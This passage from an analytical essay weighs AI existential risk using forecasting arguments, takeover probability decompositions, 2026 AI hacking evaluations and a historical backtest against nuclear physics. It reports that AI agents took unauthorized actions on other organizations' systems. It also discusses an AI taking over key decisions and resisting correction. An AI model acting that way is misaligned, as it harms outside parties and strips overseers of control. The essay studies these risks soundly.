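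Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress will be so fast. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because every round of testing on real roads had to be safe, whereas a chess program could play itself millions of times in a few hours. Much useful knowledge about medicine and society also comes from trials on people, which can't run much faster. These limits are weakest for software and mathematics, where AI can check much of its own work, so progress could be very uneven across fields.

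### How much risk a benefit could justify

Growiec and Prettner think no historical case is close enough to AI to give a probability of extinction. They break the risk into four questions:

- Will AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work arrive (p₁)?
- If so, will it take over the main decisions (p₂)?
- Will its goals conflict with human interests from the start (p₃)?
- If they don't, will it later become harmful and resist correction (p₄)?

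The probability of disaster is then p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If each of the four probabilities is 50 per cent, the total is 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations, because nobody has measured any of them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then ask how much risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In one example, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, and an imaginary planner who values everyone's welfare discounts future welfare by 3 per cent a year. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which they call γ.

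| Value of γ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The middle figure comes from the paper's table, although one sentence in the text misprints it as 0.0028 per cent. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of γ above 1. At those values, a very rich person gains little from becoming richer, so almost no amount of growth makes up for a substantial chance of death. Even Freitas-Groff's lowest Jeffreys estimate, about 0.5 per cent, is above the limit when γ is 1.5.

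The comparison omits one of AI's main possible benefits, though, which is reducing existential risk from other sources. Growiec and Prettner assume there is no existential risk in the world without an AI takeover. If people already face a substantial risk from engineered pandemics and AI could remove much of it, a planner should accept more risk from AI than the table suggests. The answer would then depend on AI's net effect on total existential risk, which Growiec and Prettner don't estimate.

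### Evidence from 2026

Describing AI as a tool has become harder to defend. In 2026, AI agents being tested took unauthorized actions on other organizations' real computer systems. Unlike factory machines that injure people when they malfunction, these agents chose how to get around obstacles. The incidents were small enough to investigate and learn from, as airlines do with near misses, but people can rely on learning this way only while failures stay that small.

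Tests show that AI models have quickly become better at hacking. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack that required 32 steps to take over a company's network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had ever completed it. No one was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could have taken over a well-protected one.

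The same ability can help defenders. Anthropic reported in March that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, including 14 serious ones. When researchers asked it to turn known flaws into working attacks, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. This gap between finding and exploiting flaws seemed to favour defence, but Mythos Preview, announced the following month, produced 181 working attacks in a similar test. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in a single release.

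These results fit Kapoor and Narayanan's view that much depends on the balance between attack and defence. Mozilla benefited because it had access to the model before most attackers and can update its browser quickly. Many hospitals and factories can't update their systems as easily, and slow updates helped NotPetya spread.

Other evidence is hard to check. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, the prompt ran to thousands of lines, and Google released neither the prompt nor the code. Even so, according to the newsletter, agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods almost unaided.

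AI's best-measured protective benefit outside computing is probably in weather forecasting, where it has extended the useful range of some forecasts by most of a day. For catastrophic risk, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers matters most in pandemics, but the evidence is thinnest there because nobody can release a dangerous germ to test it.

### What would the record have predicted in 1930?

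One way to test historical comparisons is to apply them to a technology whose later history is known. The following backtest is an original illustration, not a published result. A hypothetical forecaster in 1930 knows that atoms contain a great deal of energy but has only earlier inventions to judge by.

A forecaster assessing nuclear physics in advance might reasonably have listed ten earlier threatening inventions: gunpowder, ocean-going ships, steam power, railways, high explosives, machine guns, submarines, aircraft, poison gas and bacteriology. None had caused extinction, so Freitas-Groff's formula would have given nuclear physics a 4.5 per cent chance of causing it, the same chance it gives AI today when ten categories are used. The forecaster could also have drawn more specific lessons from the record.

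| Question | What the record to 1930 suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How large could an explosion be? | A few thousand tons of TNT, as at Halifax, Canada, in 1917 | 50 million tons, in a Soviet test in 1961 |
| How long from discovery to use? | Decades, as with electricity | Under 7 years for the bomb, 18 for a commercial power station |
| Would armies use it widely? | Yes, as they used gas and aircraft | Two bombs in 1945 and none since |
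| How many great-power wars from 1945 to 2026? | About four, at the rate since 1815 | One at most |
| Would it cause extinction? | 4.5% chance | Not so far |

Anyone predicting the effect of nuclear weapons from the record of earlier weapons would have badly underestimated the size of the worst case and overestimated how often armies would use the bomb. In a thousand years, chemists had made explosives only a few times more powerful per kilogram than gunpowder. Splitting the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium releases almost 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. People could not have predicted this increase from earlier weapons, but they had a strong hint of it from the physics of radioactivity.

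Knowing the physics didn't guarantee a good forecast either, and a forecaster who consulted informed people could have heard opposite views. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but in 1930 the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Robert Millikan assured the public that nature made it impossible for people to do damage on such a scale.

Comparing nuclear weapons with nuclear power is more useful. Both depended on the discovery of fission in 1938, but a wartime government could build a few bombs without persuading anyone to adopt a new product, while electric utilities had to wait for reactors that were safe, reliable and affordable. Nuclear power was more like a normal technology than the bomb was, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between economic effects and misuse.

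Choosing nuclear physics also makes the record look worse than a random choice might, because it turned out to be the most dangerous science of its time. People in the 1930s feared "death rays" too. When the British government asked scientists in 1935 whether one was possible, their calculations showed that it wasn't, but the same work led to radar, which helped defend Britain in 1940. A fair backtest would include many inventions that seemed alarming but never became dangerous, but few people kept lists of them.

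### Few cases, and none of them independent

Industrialization, chemistry, nuclear physics, aviation and computing are not independent cases. The chemical industry grew out of industrialization, and physicists used early computers to design hydrogen bombs. Bombers would have mattered much less to catastrophic risk without nuclear weapons. If there are at most five independent cases, the Jeffreys estimate for the next technology rises from 4.5 to at least 8.3 per cent, only because there is less evidence.

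The full effects of some past technologies are also not yet known. There has been no nuclear war in 81 years, but the weapons still exist, so it is too early to count them as a safe invention. It is also too early to judge coal and oil, because much of the warming they cause is still to come.

The cases can still disprove some general claims. A technology can make the worst case far worse than anything before it, so the absence of earlier catastrophes doesn't guarantee safety. People can also control a global danger before it causes a global catastrophe, as they did with CFCs. The cases include counterexamples to the claims that AI must end in disaster because it is powerful and that it must be safe because electricity was.

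Past technologies can't provide a probability of existential catastrophe from AI. Suppose five independent technologies each had a 10 per cent chance of causing one, the same as Ord's figure for AI. The chance of avoiding catastrophe with all five would be 59 per cent. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance, it would be 98 per cent. A record of no catastrophes is only about 1.7 times as likely under the lower figure, far too little to settle a disagreement between estimates that differ by a factor of 20.
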